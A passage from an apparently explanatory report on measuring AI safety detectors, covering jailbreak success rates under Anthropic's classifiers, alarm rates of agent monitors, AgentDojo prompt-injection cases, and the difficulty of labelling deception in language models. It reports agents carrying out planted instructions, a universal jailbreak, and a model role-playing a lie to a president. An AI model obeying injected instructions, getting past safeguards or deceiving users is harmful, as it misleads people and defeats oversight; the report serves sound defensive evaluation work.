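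Publishers should give d for each model and dataset, with its sign. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) compares honest and deceptive responses by their entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, d ranged from −0.98 to +0.46. On one dataset, deceptive responses had higher entropy than honest ones in the two smaller models, but lower entropy in the two larger ones. An average over all 12 would hide this reversal, and a detector built on the smaller models would rank responses in the wrong order on the larger ones.

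### The effect of a safeguard

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies, to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from giving out information about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the success rate of synthetic jailbreak prompts fell from 86% to 4.4%. The paper also reports that the success rate fell from about 14% to 0.5% when an earlier prototype with a broader remit was tested on a sample of prompts that people had written while trying to break it.

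| | Synthetic prompts | Prompts written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Success without classifiers | 86% | 14% |
| Success with classifiers | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Absolute reduction | 81.6 points | 13.5 points |
| Relative reduction | 95% | 96% |
| Successes divided by | 20 | 28 |
| Odds of success divided by | 133 | 32 |

The absolute reduction is the difference between the two success rates, and the relative reduction is that difference as a share of the starting rate. The odds are the number of successes per failure. On the synthetic prompts, the odds fell from 86/14, or 6.1, to 4.4/95.6, or 0.046. Dividing the first by the second gives 133, which a reader could easily mistake for 133 times fewer successful attacks, when there were about 20 times fewer. If successes are rare at the start, the ratio of the odds is close to the ratio of the success rates, as in the right-hand column. Odds are convenient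 in statistical models, but a publisher who reports them should also give both success rates.

Even "95%" can mean two things here. The classifiers removed 95% of the successful attacks, and the guarded model blocked 95.6% of all attacks. These figures are close only because the attack success rate was high without the classifiers. For the prompts written by people, the classifiers removed 96% of the successes, while the guarded model blocked 99.5% of all attempts. The unguarded model already blocked 86% of those attempts.

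### Baseline, attack set and cost

The 86% success rate is for Claude with its ordinary safety training but no classifiers. It is high partly because Sharma and colleagues discarded prompts that failed against a version of the model without safety training. This is sensible, since a prompt that never works can't be used to test a defence, but it increases the absolute reduction. Had they added an equal number of prompts that always fail, the classifiers would have cut the success rate from 43% to 2.2%. The relative reduction would still be 95%, but the absolute reduction would be 41 percentage points instead of 82.

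The relative reduction is therefore the steadier of the two, but it applies only to the attacks in the set. The summary describes the set as 10,000 synthetic prompts, while the paper gives its result for 5,681 attempts that used techniques held out from the classifiers' training. Sharma and colleagues think the 14% baseline for prompts written by people was low because the participants had reworded the questions to get past the classifiers, sometimes so much that the answers were no longer very harmful.

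Neither set shows what a persistent attacker can do. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking it. Four got answers to all eight, one of them using a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every question. A model with an attack success rate of 4.4% per prompt can still fail completely against one person, and that person might use the answers to build a weapon.

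A reported reduction in attack success needs to be accompanied by the refusal rate on ordinary traffic, because a classifier that refuses everything reduces attack success to zero. The prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later version, which produced the 4.4%, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, which is too few to be statistically significant. It also raised computing costs by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points come from different systems, so presenting them together would describe a system that nobody tested. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on some users.

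### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the defence. Their exchange classifier reads each reply together with its prompt. The two-stage cascade starts with a classifier that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. The production version uses a probe as the first stage and combines the probe's score with the second classifier's. To measure robustness, they count high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

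| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability rate fell by 73% from the previous generation to the production version, from 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to one in 198,000. One more discovery would have doubled the new rate. These rates can't be compared with the earlier figures of 86% and 4.4%, because the earlier test counted successful prompts in a fixed set, while this one divides the number of serious breaches by all the queries people sent while looking for them.

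The change in refusals depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic announced the production version's 0.05% as "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system", starting from 0.38. But the 0.38 was an increase, in percentage points, over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, whereas the 0.05% is the share of traffic the new system flagged during a month of running in the background. Compared with the previous generation as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt and measured it, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by 32%. Compared with the two-stage cascade, refusals rose by 39%, but vulnerabilities per query fell by 42%.

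## Turning error rates into expected alarms

An operator needs to know how many alarms to expect each day and how many of them will be true. Calculating these numbers requires the volume of traffic and the base rate as well as the TPR and FPR.

Let N be the number of items the detector screens and π the base rate. Then Nπ items are positive and N(1 − π) are negative, so:

true alarms = N × π × TPR

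false alarms = N × (1 − π) × FPR

Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. N cancels, which leaves:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose the example detector screens one million chatbot requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 999,900 harmless ones. The table also shows what happens if 1 in 100 is harmful.

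| Base rate | FPR | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 37 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 14 of 100 | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 3,721 of 10,000 | 9,900 | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 1,378 of 10,000 | 990 | 58% |

The number of false alarms hardly differs between the two base rates, because nearly all the traffic is harmless in both. An operator who doesn't know the base rate can therefore estimate the number of false alarms by multiplying the traffic by the FPR, which is roughly right as long as positives are rare. Precision is much harder to forecast, since it changes almost in proportion to the base rate.

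Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges the formula to show how good a detector has to be to reach a given precision:

TPR / FPR ≥ precision / (1 − precision) × (1 − π) / π

At a base rate of 1%, a precision of 50% requires a TPR 99 times the FPR, and a precision of 90% requires a TPR 891 times the FPR. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a precision of 50% requires a TPR 9,999 times the FPR, so even a detector that catches every harmful request needs an FPR of about 0.01% or less. The example detector's TPR is 37 times its FPR when the FPR is 1%, and 138 times when the FPR is 0.1%. The ratio reaches 9,999 only at a threshold of about 5.4, where the detector would catch roughly one harmful request a month.

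Pollanen studies the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent offence while awaiting trial. At a base rate of 3%, the ratio must be about 32 for half the "high risk" flags to be right. Pollanen estimates that current tools reach 2 to 6, so 6% to 16% of their flags would be right. Converting the scores into better-calibrated probabilities wouldn't help, because it doesn't change their order.

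### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known statement of this problem is about lie detection in people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a US agency that gives a polygraph test to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an AUC of 0.90, which is higher than the Council expected of real polygraph tests.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Others who fail | Spies who pass |
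|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the first threshold, one in 201 of those who fail is a spy. At the second, it is about one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass. The second threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9% accuracy of passing everyone without a test. A 2002 summary by the National Academies makes clear that the example assumes none of the spies uses countermeasures, which also makes the test look better.

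If the same test were instead used in a criminal investigation where half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council therefore warned against assuming that a test that works on suspects is good enough for screening employees.

It also argued that the base rate matters far more than the test's accuracy. Tables from the National Academies Press give the number of false positives per true positive when the threshold is set to catch half of the deceivers. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts this number from 232 to 70. Keeping the AUC at 0.90 and raising the base rate to 1 in 100 cuts it from 70 to 7. The tables stop at an AUC of 0.90, but a detector with normally distributed scores and d = 4, set to catch half of the positives, would raise only one false alarm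 for every 16 true ones at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A detector can therefore be useful for rare positives in principle, but only if it is far better than a polygraph and few harmless items have extreme scores.

### The unit of alarm

So far, each alarm has concerned a single request. But an AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and a monitor that scores every step can raise a false alarm at any of them. If one alarm stops the task or sends it to a reviewer, the per-step FPR understates how often harmless tasks are interrupted.

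Gao gives the arithmetic. With an FPR of p per step, a harmless step passes without an alarm with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

FPR per task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an FPR of 5% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. An operator who runs 1,000 harmless ten-step tasks a day and mistakes the 5% for a per-task rate would expect 50 interrupted tasks a day and get about 400.

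Steps in one task are rarely independent. If a monitor's false alarm rate is 5% per step, its rate per ten-step task could be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms all fall in the same few tasks, to 50%, if no two fall in the same task. To find where a monitor falls in this range, the tester has to count the tasks that had a false alarm, because more data on single steps won't help. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do the equivalent for a model's output in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, where they define the false alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

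Longer tasks also make harm in a single step harder to catch. To keep the FPR per task at 1% over ten independent steps, the FPR per step has to be about 0.1%. At that setting, the example detector catches a single harmful step 14% of the time, compared with 37% if the task had only one step. If all ten steps are harmful, the detector has ten chances to catch the harm and flags 77% of the tasks.

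The problem affects anyone who combines verdicts on individual steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to find errors in physics solutions. In one condition, the models saw one step at a time, and a solution counted as flagged if any of its steps was flagged. They report this condition separately from those in which the models read whole solutions, partly because its false positives build up as solutions get longer.

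### Detection within a false alarm budget

Gao's study measured what activation monitors catch when false alarms are limited in this way. For each monitor, Gao set thresholds for false alarm limits of 5% and 10%, using calibration items kept separate from the test items. Each threshold had to be strict enough to give 95% confidence that the true rate of false alarms was within the limit.

The first setting tests whether a monitor recognises high-stakes inputs, and the second tests whether it can predict that the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. The third uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result containing a planted instruction. The monitor predicts whether the agent will carry out that instruction. Gao ran each AgentDojo case ten times and counted alarms per case. The combined monitors in the table use both activations and features of the text.

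| Setting and monitor | AUC | TPR, 5% budget | Realised FPR | TPR, 10% budget | Realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, combined | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

The first two monitors are better than they may look. Their realised FPRs were well below 5%, so some of the misses come from strict thresholds. One monitor had an AUC of 0.957 and caught 64% of the high-stakes inputs at an FPR of 0.7%. Two normal curves of equal spread with the same AUC would give a TPR of about 48% at that FPR. The monitor still missed over a third of the high-stakes inputs.

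The last row shows the sharpest contrast between AUC and detection rate. A monitor with an AUC of 0.922 detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once. This was a secondary analysis, and part of the contrast may arise because the AUC is for single runs while the detection rate is for cases of ten runs.

On AgentDojo, the three main monitors exceeded the 10% budget, raising false alarms in 14 or 15 of 75 cases (18.7% to 20%). For the monitor that used activations alone, Gao calculates about a 0.2% chance of 14 or more false alarms if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The harmless test cases therefore probably differed from those used to set the threshold. False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of task. At the 5% budget, the text-based monitor's FPR was 3% overall but 14% on tasks involving Slack,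 the workplace messaging service.

A fourth setting, agents working in a web browser, had too few harmless calibration items to set a threshold at either budget, so a monitor with an AUC of 0.874 had no usable operating point.

In Gao's first two settings, adding activations to the text features raised the TPR at the 5% budget by 26 and 11 percentage points. Gao had already seen earlier benchmark results in those settings. The AgentDojo test covers one attack on one small model and had 38 positive cases, below the minimum of 40 set in advance. Making ten attempts per case is also a stress test, since an agent in ordinary use might try once. The study therefore can't show how often activation monitors fail, and Gao doesn't claim that it does.

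### Setting the threshold from a cap or from capacity

Gao's budgets cap the FPR before anyone looks at the TPR. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* recommends the same for AI-text detectors and calls the limit a "policy cap". The user chooses the highest acceptable FPR, then adjusts each detector's threshold until its FPR on relevant human-written text is within the cap. The user can then compare detectors by how much AI text they miss. The cap means the same thing for every detector, whatever the scale of its scores, and the user doesn't need access to the detector's internals.

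Jabarian and Imas use 0.5% as an example of a strict cap, which only one of their four detectors met without missing much more AI text. Whether 0.5% is strict depends on the number of items. At a university where students submit 50,000 essays of their own a year, it allows 250 false accusations. It is safer to start from the number of false accusations the university could accept, say ten, and divide, which gives a cap of 0.02%. (Testing a detector at so low an FPR takes a great many human-written essays.)

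A common alternative is to choose the threshold that maximises TPR − FPR, a quantity called Youden's J. For the example detector this threshold is 1, midway between the two means. With a million daily requests, 100 of them harmful, it would catch 84 harmful requests and raise 159,000 false alarms. Youden's J gives a percentage point of TPR the same weight as a percentage point of FPR, although here a point of TPR is one request and a point of FPR is 9,999.

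Reviewers' time may limit the number of alarms more tightly than any policy does. A team that can check 500 alarms a day needs an FPR of about 0.05%. At that rate, the example detector's threshold is 3.29 and it catches 10 of the 100 harmful requests. The operator can find this threshold without labelled data, by raising it until recent traffic produces 500 alarms a day. However, the number of reviewers is unrelated to the harm done by the 90 missed requests. Calculating what a larger team would catch shows what the staffing limit means for detection. With twice the staff, the team could check 1,000 alarms a day and catch 14 of the harmful requests.

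The order in which reviewers check alarms can also matter. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from agent monitors on benchmark data. Between 39% and 58% were false, depending on the monitor and dataset. The share would probably be higher in real use, since unsafe runs should be rarer than on a safety benchmark. True and false alarms were mixed throughout the range of scores, so a higher threshold would have removed both. Yan and colleagues instead trained a second model to rank the alarms by how likely they were to be false. Reviewers who check only the top 5% of this ranking find a third more false alarms than with the strongest comparable method.

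### Setting the threshold from costs

If the operator can put a price on each error, the best threshold follows from the base rate and the score distributions. Suppose that a false alarm costs $5 in reviewer time, that a missed harmful request does $10,000 of damage on average, and that a caught one does none. These figures are invented. On the million daily requests with 100 harmful ones, the example detector's costs are:

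| Threshold | FPR | Harmful requests missed | False alarms | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.9% | 16 | 158,600 | $952,000 |
| 1.80 | 3.6% | 42 | 35,600 | $600,000 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63 | 10,000 | $678,000 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 86 | 1,000 | $867,000 |
| No detector | – | 100 | 0 | $1,000,000 |

The cheapest threshold, 1.80, comes from asking when a single alarm pays for itself. For the example detector, a score s is e^(2s − 2) times as likely for a positive as for a negative. With M for the cost of a miss and F for the cost of a false alarm, an alarm at score s is worthwhile if:

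π × e^(2s − 2) × M ≥ (1 − π) × F

Solving for s gives the threshold:

threshold = 1 + ½ × ln( (1 − π)F / (πM) )

With the figures above, the fraction is about 5, and half its logarithm is 0.80. A request with exactly this score has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful, which matches the ratio of the two costs. The 10% risk threshold for ovarian surgery discussed earlier is based on the same reasoning.

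The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of each error. If a miss cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, the best threshold would be 2.96, and the detector would catch 17 harmful requests and save only 9% of the cost of having no detector. The cheapest threshold may also be impractical. At five minutes per alarm, 35,600 false alarms would take about 370 full-time reviewers, so in practice the number of alarms the team can review would determine the threshold.

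The calculation also assumes that acting on a true alarm prevents the harm. *RESCUE* (2026) tested this for monitors that interrupt a robot when they predict that it will fail. One monitor ranked failures well, but a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 26.5%. Another raised false alarms only 2.3% of the time, yet intervening on its alarms still did more harm than good by the study's estimate. A low FPR helps little if the intervention comes at the wrong moment or itself does damage.

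The harms from false alarms and missed detections are hard to add up when they fall on different people. A student wrongly accused of cheating gains nothing from the essays the detector correctly flags, so a total that offsets one against the other would be hard to defend to that student. In such cases, it is better to set a cap on false alarms.

### When low precision is acceptable

At the cheapest threshold in the example, only about one alarm in 600 is true. Running a detector this way can still be sensible if an alarm only triggers a second check that takes few resources, as in the two-stage cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built. Suppose the example detector runs at a threshold of 1 and passes the requests it flags to a slower classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests at an FPR of 0.1%. The first stage passes on 84 harmful requests and about 158,600 harmless ones. The second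 flags 76 of the harmful requests and 159 of the harmless ones, so the final precision is 32%, and the slower classifier processes only 16% of the traffic.

These numbers hold only if the second check is as accurate on the items the first stage flags as on ordinary ones. It may not be, because a harmless chemistry question that one classifier wrongly flags could easily be flagged by another. If the second stage's FPR on those items were 1%, there would be 1,586 false alarms and precision would fall to 5%. Its FPR should therefore be measured on harmless items that the first stage has flagged. The second check also cannot recover the 16 harmful requests that the first stage let through.

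The objection also depends on a better check being available. The National Research Council compared the polygraph with medical screening. Doctors use imperfect screening tests, but only occasionally for very rare diseases, and in those cases either the test is far more accurate than a polygraph or a more accurate follow-up test exists. The Council knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph. It advised that if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against the employee.

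Low precision is much harder to justify when an alarm triggers a harmful action before anyone has checked it. For a court that detains everyone a tool flags, Pollanen measures the burden as the number of people detained for each violent offence prevented, which is 1 divided by the precision. At a precision of 5%, that is 20 people. Blocking a user's account or stopping an agent halfway through a task is less serious, but it also happens before anyone has checked the alarm.

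A long run of false alarms also makes people less willing to act on the next one, as Yan and colleagues note. If the example detector runs at an FPR of 1% and 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a reviewer who dismisses every alarm unread will be right 99.6% of the time. The operator can check for this by planting known harmful requests in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

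## Describing the conditions of the test

The same detector can have an AUC of 0.73 in one test and 0.92 in another without any change to its code. The result depends on conditions such as which items the tester chose, how they labelled them and how they set the threshold. A reader who doesn't know these conditions can't tell whether a high AUC is due to a good detector or an easy test.

### Case selection

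Testing a detector requires sorting items into two groups, harmful and harmless. Harm comes in degrees, so the tester has to decide where to draw the line and whether to keep the items close to it. Dropping those items makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the ones a detector is most likely to get wrong.

Suppose a detector's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the harmfulness of requests, and both are normally distributed. One tester splits all requests at the median harmfulness. Another compares only the most and least harmful quarters, and a third compares only the most and least harmful tenths.

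| Groups compared | Requests left out | d | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower halves | None | 0.87 | 0.73 | 7% |
| Top and bottom quarters | 50% | 1.41 | 0.84 | 18% |
| Top and bottom tenths | 80% | 1.97 | 0.92 | 36% |

The last row comes from the following calculation. Requests in the most harmful tenth are on average 1.755 standard deviations more harmful than the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, their average score is half as far above the mean score, at 0.88 standard deviations. The average for the least harmful tenth is equally far below it, so the gap between the groups is 1.755. Scores within each tenth have a standard deviation of 0.89, so d is 1.97. The formulas given earlier for normal scores then closely approximate the AUC and TPR.

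In the last row, this weak detector looks almost the same as the example detector, which has a d of 2, but the two differ in use. With a threshold that flags 1% of the least harmful tenth, the weak detector would flag about 4% of the whole lower half and catch only 19% of the upper half.

Medical researchers have measured how much the choice of people tested affects a test's reported accuracy. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, analysed 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of medical tests. Some studies tested a group of people with the disease and a separate control group, while others tested the patients a clinic would see. The diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it, was 3.0 times as high in the studies with separate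 groups (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5).

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* attributes the bias to patients who are "the sickest of the sick", which raises the TPR, and controls who are the healthiest of the healthy, which lowers the FPR. It also calls the finding a threefold overestimate of performance, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. At a threshold of 1, the example detector has a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16%, which gives a diagnostic odds ratio of about 28. A third of that ratio corresponds to a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%. The factor of three is an average over many medical tests, so nobody can use it to correct the result of a particular detector.

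Tests of AI detectors also often take positives and negatives from separate collections. In *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a linear classifier trained on a model's activations at the third token of its reasoning distinguished harmful requests from benign ones with an AUC of 0.997. Another linear classifier, which also read activations early in the reasoning, distinguished unsafe from safe reasoning about the same request with an AUC of 0.698. A publisher could describe either result as the AUC for detecting unsafe behaviour, although the tasks are different.

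### Labels for deception

Some labels are easy to defend. For example, a passage that a known author published before 2022 is almost certainly human-written. Deception is much harder to label because it depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and describes three obstacles to labelling it.

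Misleading behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that only wants to play in the garden may whine at the door because whining has worked before, without having any idea what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be similar. To show that the behaviour is strategic, a researcher has to change the situation, for instance by making the listener sceptical, and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

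Role-play is another obstacle. In an example from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure and described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist would. MASK's rule would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. When they asked Gemini to guess the job of the person who wrote such a prompt, it often answered AI safety researcher, but it rarely gave that answer for prompts from real applications.

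Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed its belief about its identity, in which case its answers were honest. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling the model it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

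They consider five ways round these problems:

- Testers could label known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. They would still need to know what the model believes, and to decide whether a line in a fictional scene counts as a falsehood.
- They could read the model's written reasoning. An explicit plan to deceive is good evidence, but this method labels all unspoken deception as honest. It therefore can't distinguish a detector of deception from one that reacts to words about deceiving, and future models may not write such plans down.
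- They could fine-tune a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. Checking that the model has really adopted the belief takes the same methods as before, and the check gets harder if the model has also learned to hide it.
- They could study deception that occurs naturally, especially in agents whose actions contradict what they claim. Actions are better evidence than words, but natural cases have more possible explanations.
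- They could hope that detectors trained on simple cases also work on strategic deception. This may turn out to be true, but nobody can test it without examples of strategic deception.

A high AUC on today's test sets is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a scheming model, though this doesn't show that deception detectors fail. Users who mainly want to know when a chatbot contradicts facts it normally gets right have an easier problem. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use a rule that suits these users. They ask a model each question five times while it acts as an ordinary assistant, and discard questions it answers incorrectly. Any later answer that contradicts the model's ordinary one counts as a lie, even if the model is playing a flat-earther, because users receive the same false content either way. This rule doesn't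 identify intent, but other testers can apply it and get the same labels.

### Lies made to order

The easiest way to collect lies from a model is to instruct it to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares these lies with ones that a model tells because the scenario gives it an incentive. An instructed reply counts as deceptive if the prompt asked for deception, whereas a language model judged which spontaneous replies were deceptive. A probe that does well on the instructed set may have learned to recognise an instruction to lie.

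How far this could inflate a result depends on how obedient the model is. Let a be the share of lies when the prompt asks for honesty, and b the share when it asks for deception. If both prompts are equally common, the instruction matches the model's behaviour in this share of cases:

agreement = ½ × ((1 − a) + b)

This formula comes from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). If the model lies 2% of the time when the prompt asks for honesty and 90% of the time when it asks for deception, the instruction matches the model's behaviour 94% of the time, so a probe that detected only the instruction would be 94% accurate at detecting lies. In a control experiment, the researchers inserted replies that made no claim, so there was no lie to detect, and their probes still identified which instruction the model had received.

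For probes, it also matters who wrote the lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses deceptive replies written in advance by people or other models. The researchers also collected lies from the monitored model, because its activations may differ when it chooses to lie rather than reading someone else's lie. Even these lies were not fully spontaneous, because the researchers prompted for deception and kept only the replies that a judge model confirmed as deceptive.

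A report needs separate rows for instructed lies, incentivised lies and pre-written lies. A pooled AUC can be high because instructed lies are easy to detect, even though most operators care about lies that nobody instructed the model to tell.

### How the labels were checked

Labels can also favour a detector if its own output influences them. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe*, a review of blood tests for Lyme disease, found that the most common problem was that studies had used blood test results to decide who had the disease. Something similar happens if human reviewers see a detector's score before they label a conversation. Lijmer and colleagues found that the diagnostic odds ratio was 1.3 times as high when the people interpreting the reference test already knew the result of the test under study, although the confidence interval was 1.0 to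 1.9, and 1.0 would mean no effect.

The effect was larger, a factor of 2.2, in studies that checked positive and negative results with different reference tests. A company does this if it sends flagged conversations to experts and assumes that all the others are harmless. Missed attacks then count as true negatives, so the detector's TPR looks higher than it is.

When a language model does the labelling, its version is also a test condition. In one set of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 595 of 6,300 safety scores came from a fallback model instead of the judge they had requested. They reported this, but readers of most papers couldn't tell whether such a substitution had happened.

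### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the test without being what the detector is meant to find. The number of user turns is an extreme example in CoSafe, a dataset of 1,800 conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports that every positive conversation in CoSafe has three user turns and every negative has one, so counting the turns gives an AUC of 1.0. A safety detector that scores long conversations higher for any reason would do very well on this dataset.

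Mishra and colleagues built a benchmark in which every conversation has eight user turns and each harmful conversation is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. They also tested their detector on conversations between people and chatbots, all with three user turns, and it had an AUC of 0.919. The source of the conversations might explain that result, though their length can't. All 750 positives came from CoSafe and all 222 negatives from ShareGPT, so any difference in style between the two collections could help the detector tell them apart.

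A probe can separate safe from unsafe examples almost perfectly when the two come from different sources. When Zhang and colleagues trained probes to recognise unsafe reasoning, they paired some collections that contained only safe examples with another that contained only unsafe ones. In two of these pairings, a probe reached an AUC of 0.995 or higher by the first or second token of the reasoning, before the model could have reasoned about anything. They attribute this to differences in source or format, and warn against quoting the average AUC over all six groups of data, which was 0.927 for the larger model and would be 0.891 without these two.

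Shortcuts are easy to miss because a feature that looks meaningful can depend on one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counts hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" as a measure of a model's confidence in its answers to maths problems. For one model, the count had an AUC of 0.807. However, longer answers contain more of these words. After the researchers removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

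A lie detector may rely on a shortcut by detecting another concept that the model represents. Models usually tell the truth when they follow instructions, so a probe trained on lies may learn to detect disobedience. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by asking for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. In the second test, the false answer was the more probable one, and in the third, the model played a character who privately believed the false answer. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests.

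When a test contains a shortcut, a detector's score doesn't show whether the detector used it. In the scene-safety tests discussed earlier, Barrios and Barrios found a benchmark in which the unsafe images tended to be larger. Labeling as unsafe every image with a side longer than 640 pixels was 82.3% accurate, as good as or better than six of seven commercial models. On a corrected set where this rule worked no better than chance, Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 92.0%, so it can't have depended on image size.

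### Cheap baselines and matched tests

The simplest way to find a shortcut is to try to detect the target without the information a real detector should need. Useful baselines include the length of the text, a classifier that uses only word frequencies, and the detector itself with part of its input removed. On HoliSafe, another scene-safety benchmark, Barrios and Barrios removed the images and left only the users' requests. The median AUC of their 14 models was 0.80 with the images and 0.83 without them, so the benchmark does not mainly measure the ability to recognize danger in a picture.

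Baselines can beat the detector under study. Zhang and colleagues collected pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning in response to the same prompt, and tested several methods on 46 pairs:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the prompt | 0.500 |
| Probe on activations early in the reasoning | 0.698 |
| Length of the reasoning | 0.826 |
| Word frequencies in the reasoning | 0.966 |

The first row confirms that the prompt contained no useful clues. The comparison is unfair to the probe in one respect, because the probe used activations from near the start of the reasoning, while the word-frequency classifier used all of the text. An early warning might justify some loss of accuracy. But the table provides no evidence that the probe detected anything deeper than differences in wording, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it did.

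A baseline can also show how much a detector adds to a simpler method. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.81 for a probe on a smaller model, which fell to 0.73 after the researchers applied their controls. A classifier that used only text features reached 0.78, and adding the probe's score raised its AUC by about 0.04. The probe therefore provided information that the text features lacked, though much less than a reader might infer from the AUC of 0.81.

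A baseline measures how well a shortcut could do, but not how much the detector relies on it. To measure that reliance, the tester needs a matched test, in which the shortcut carries no information. To match for length, the tester can pair each positive with a negative of about the same length and discard items that have no partner. If the detector's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.60 on the matched test, most of its apparent skill came from length, whereas if it stays at 0.90, length wasn't responsible for it.

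Users need both length-matched and unmatched results to see how much a detector's accuracy depends on conversation length. If attacks take more turns than ordinary conversations, a detector that uses length will catch more of them, and a matched test will understate how well it works. But the unmatched result is more fragile, because the difference in length has to hold in the user's own traffic and attackers can easily change the length of a conversation.

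The word-count check takes almost no computing power, and the word-frequency classifier can run on a laptop. If a publisher reports an AUC without any baseline, readers cannot rule out that a trivial method would have done as well.

### Overlap between training and test items

A detector may recognise test items because it has seen them, or close copies, in training. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by standardising characters, spaces and capital letters, then searching for identical prompts in the training data and the final tests. They found none, but note that this search would miss paraphrases.

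The split between training and test data also has to keep related items together. Turns from one conversation share a user and a topic, so Mishra and colleagues put each conversation entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. This may not be enough for synthetic data. One version of their benchmark draws on a pool of 139 templates, and two conversations from the same template can be near copies of each other, so splitting by template would be stricter.

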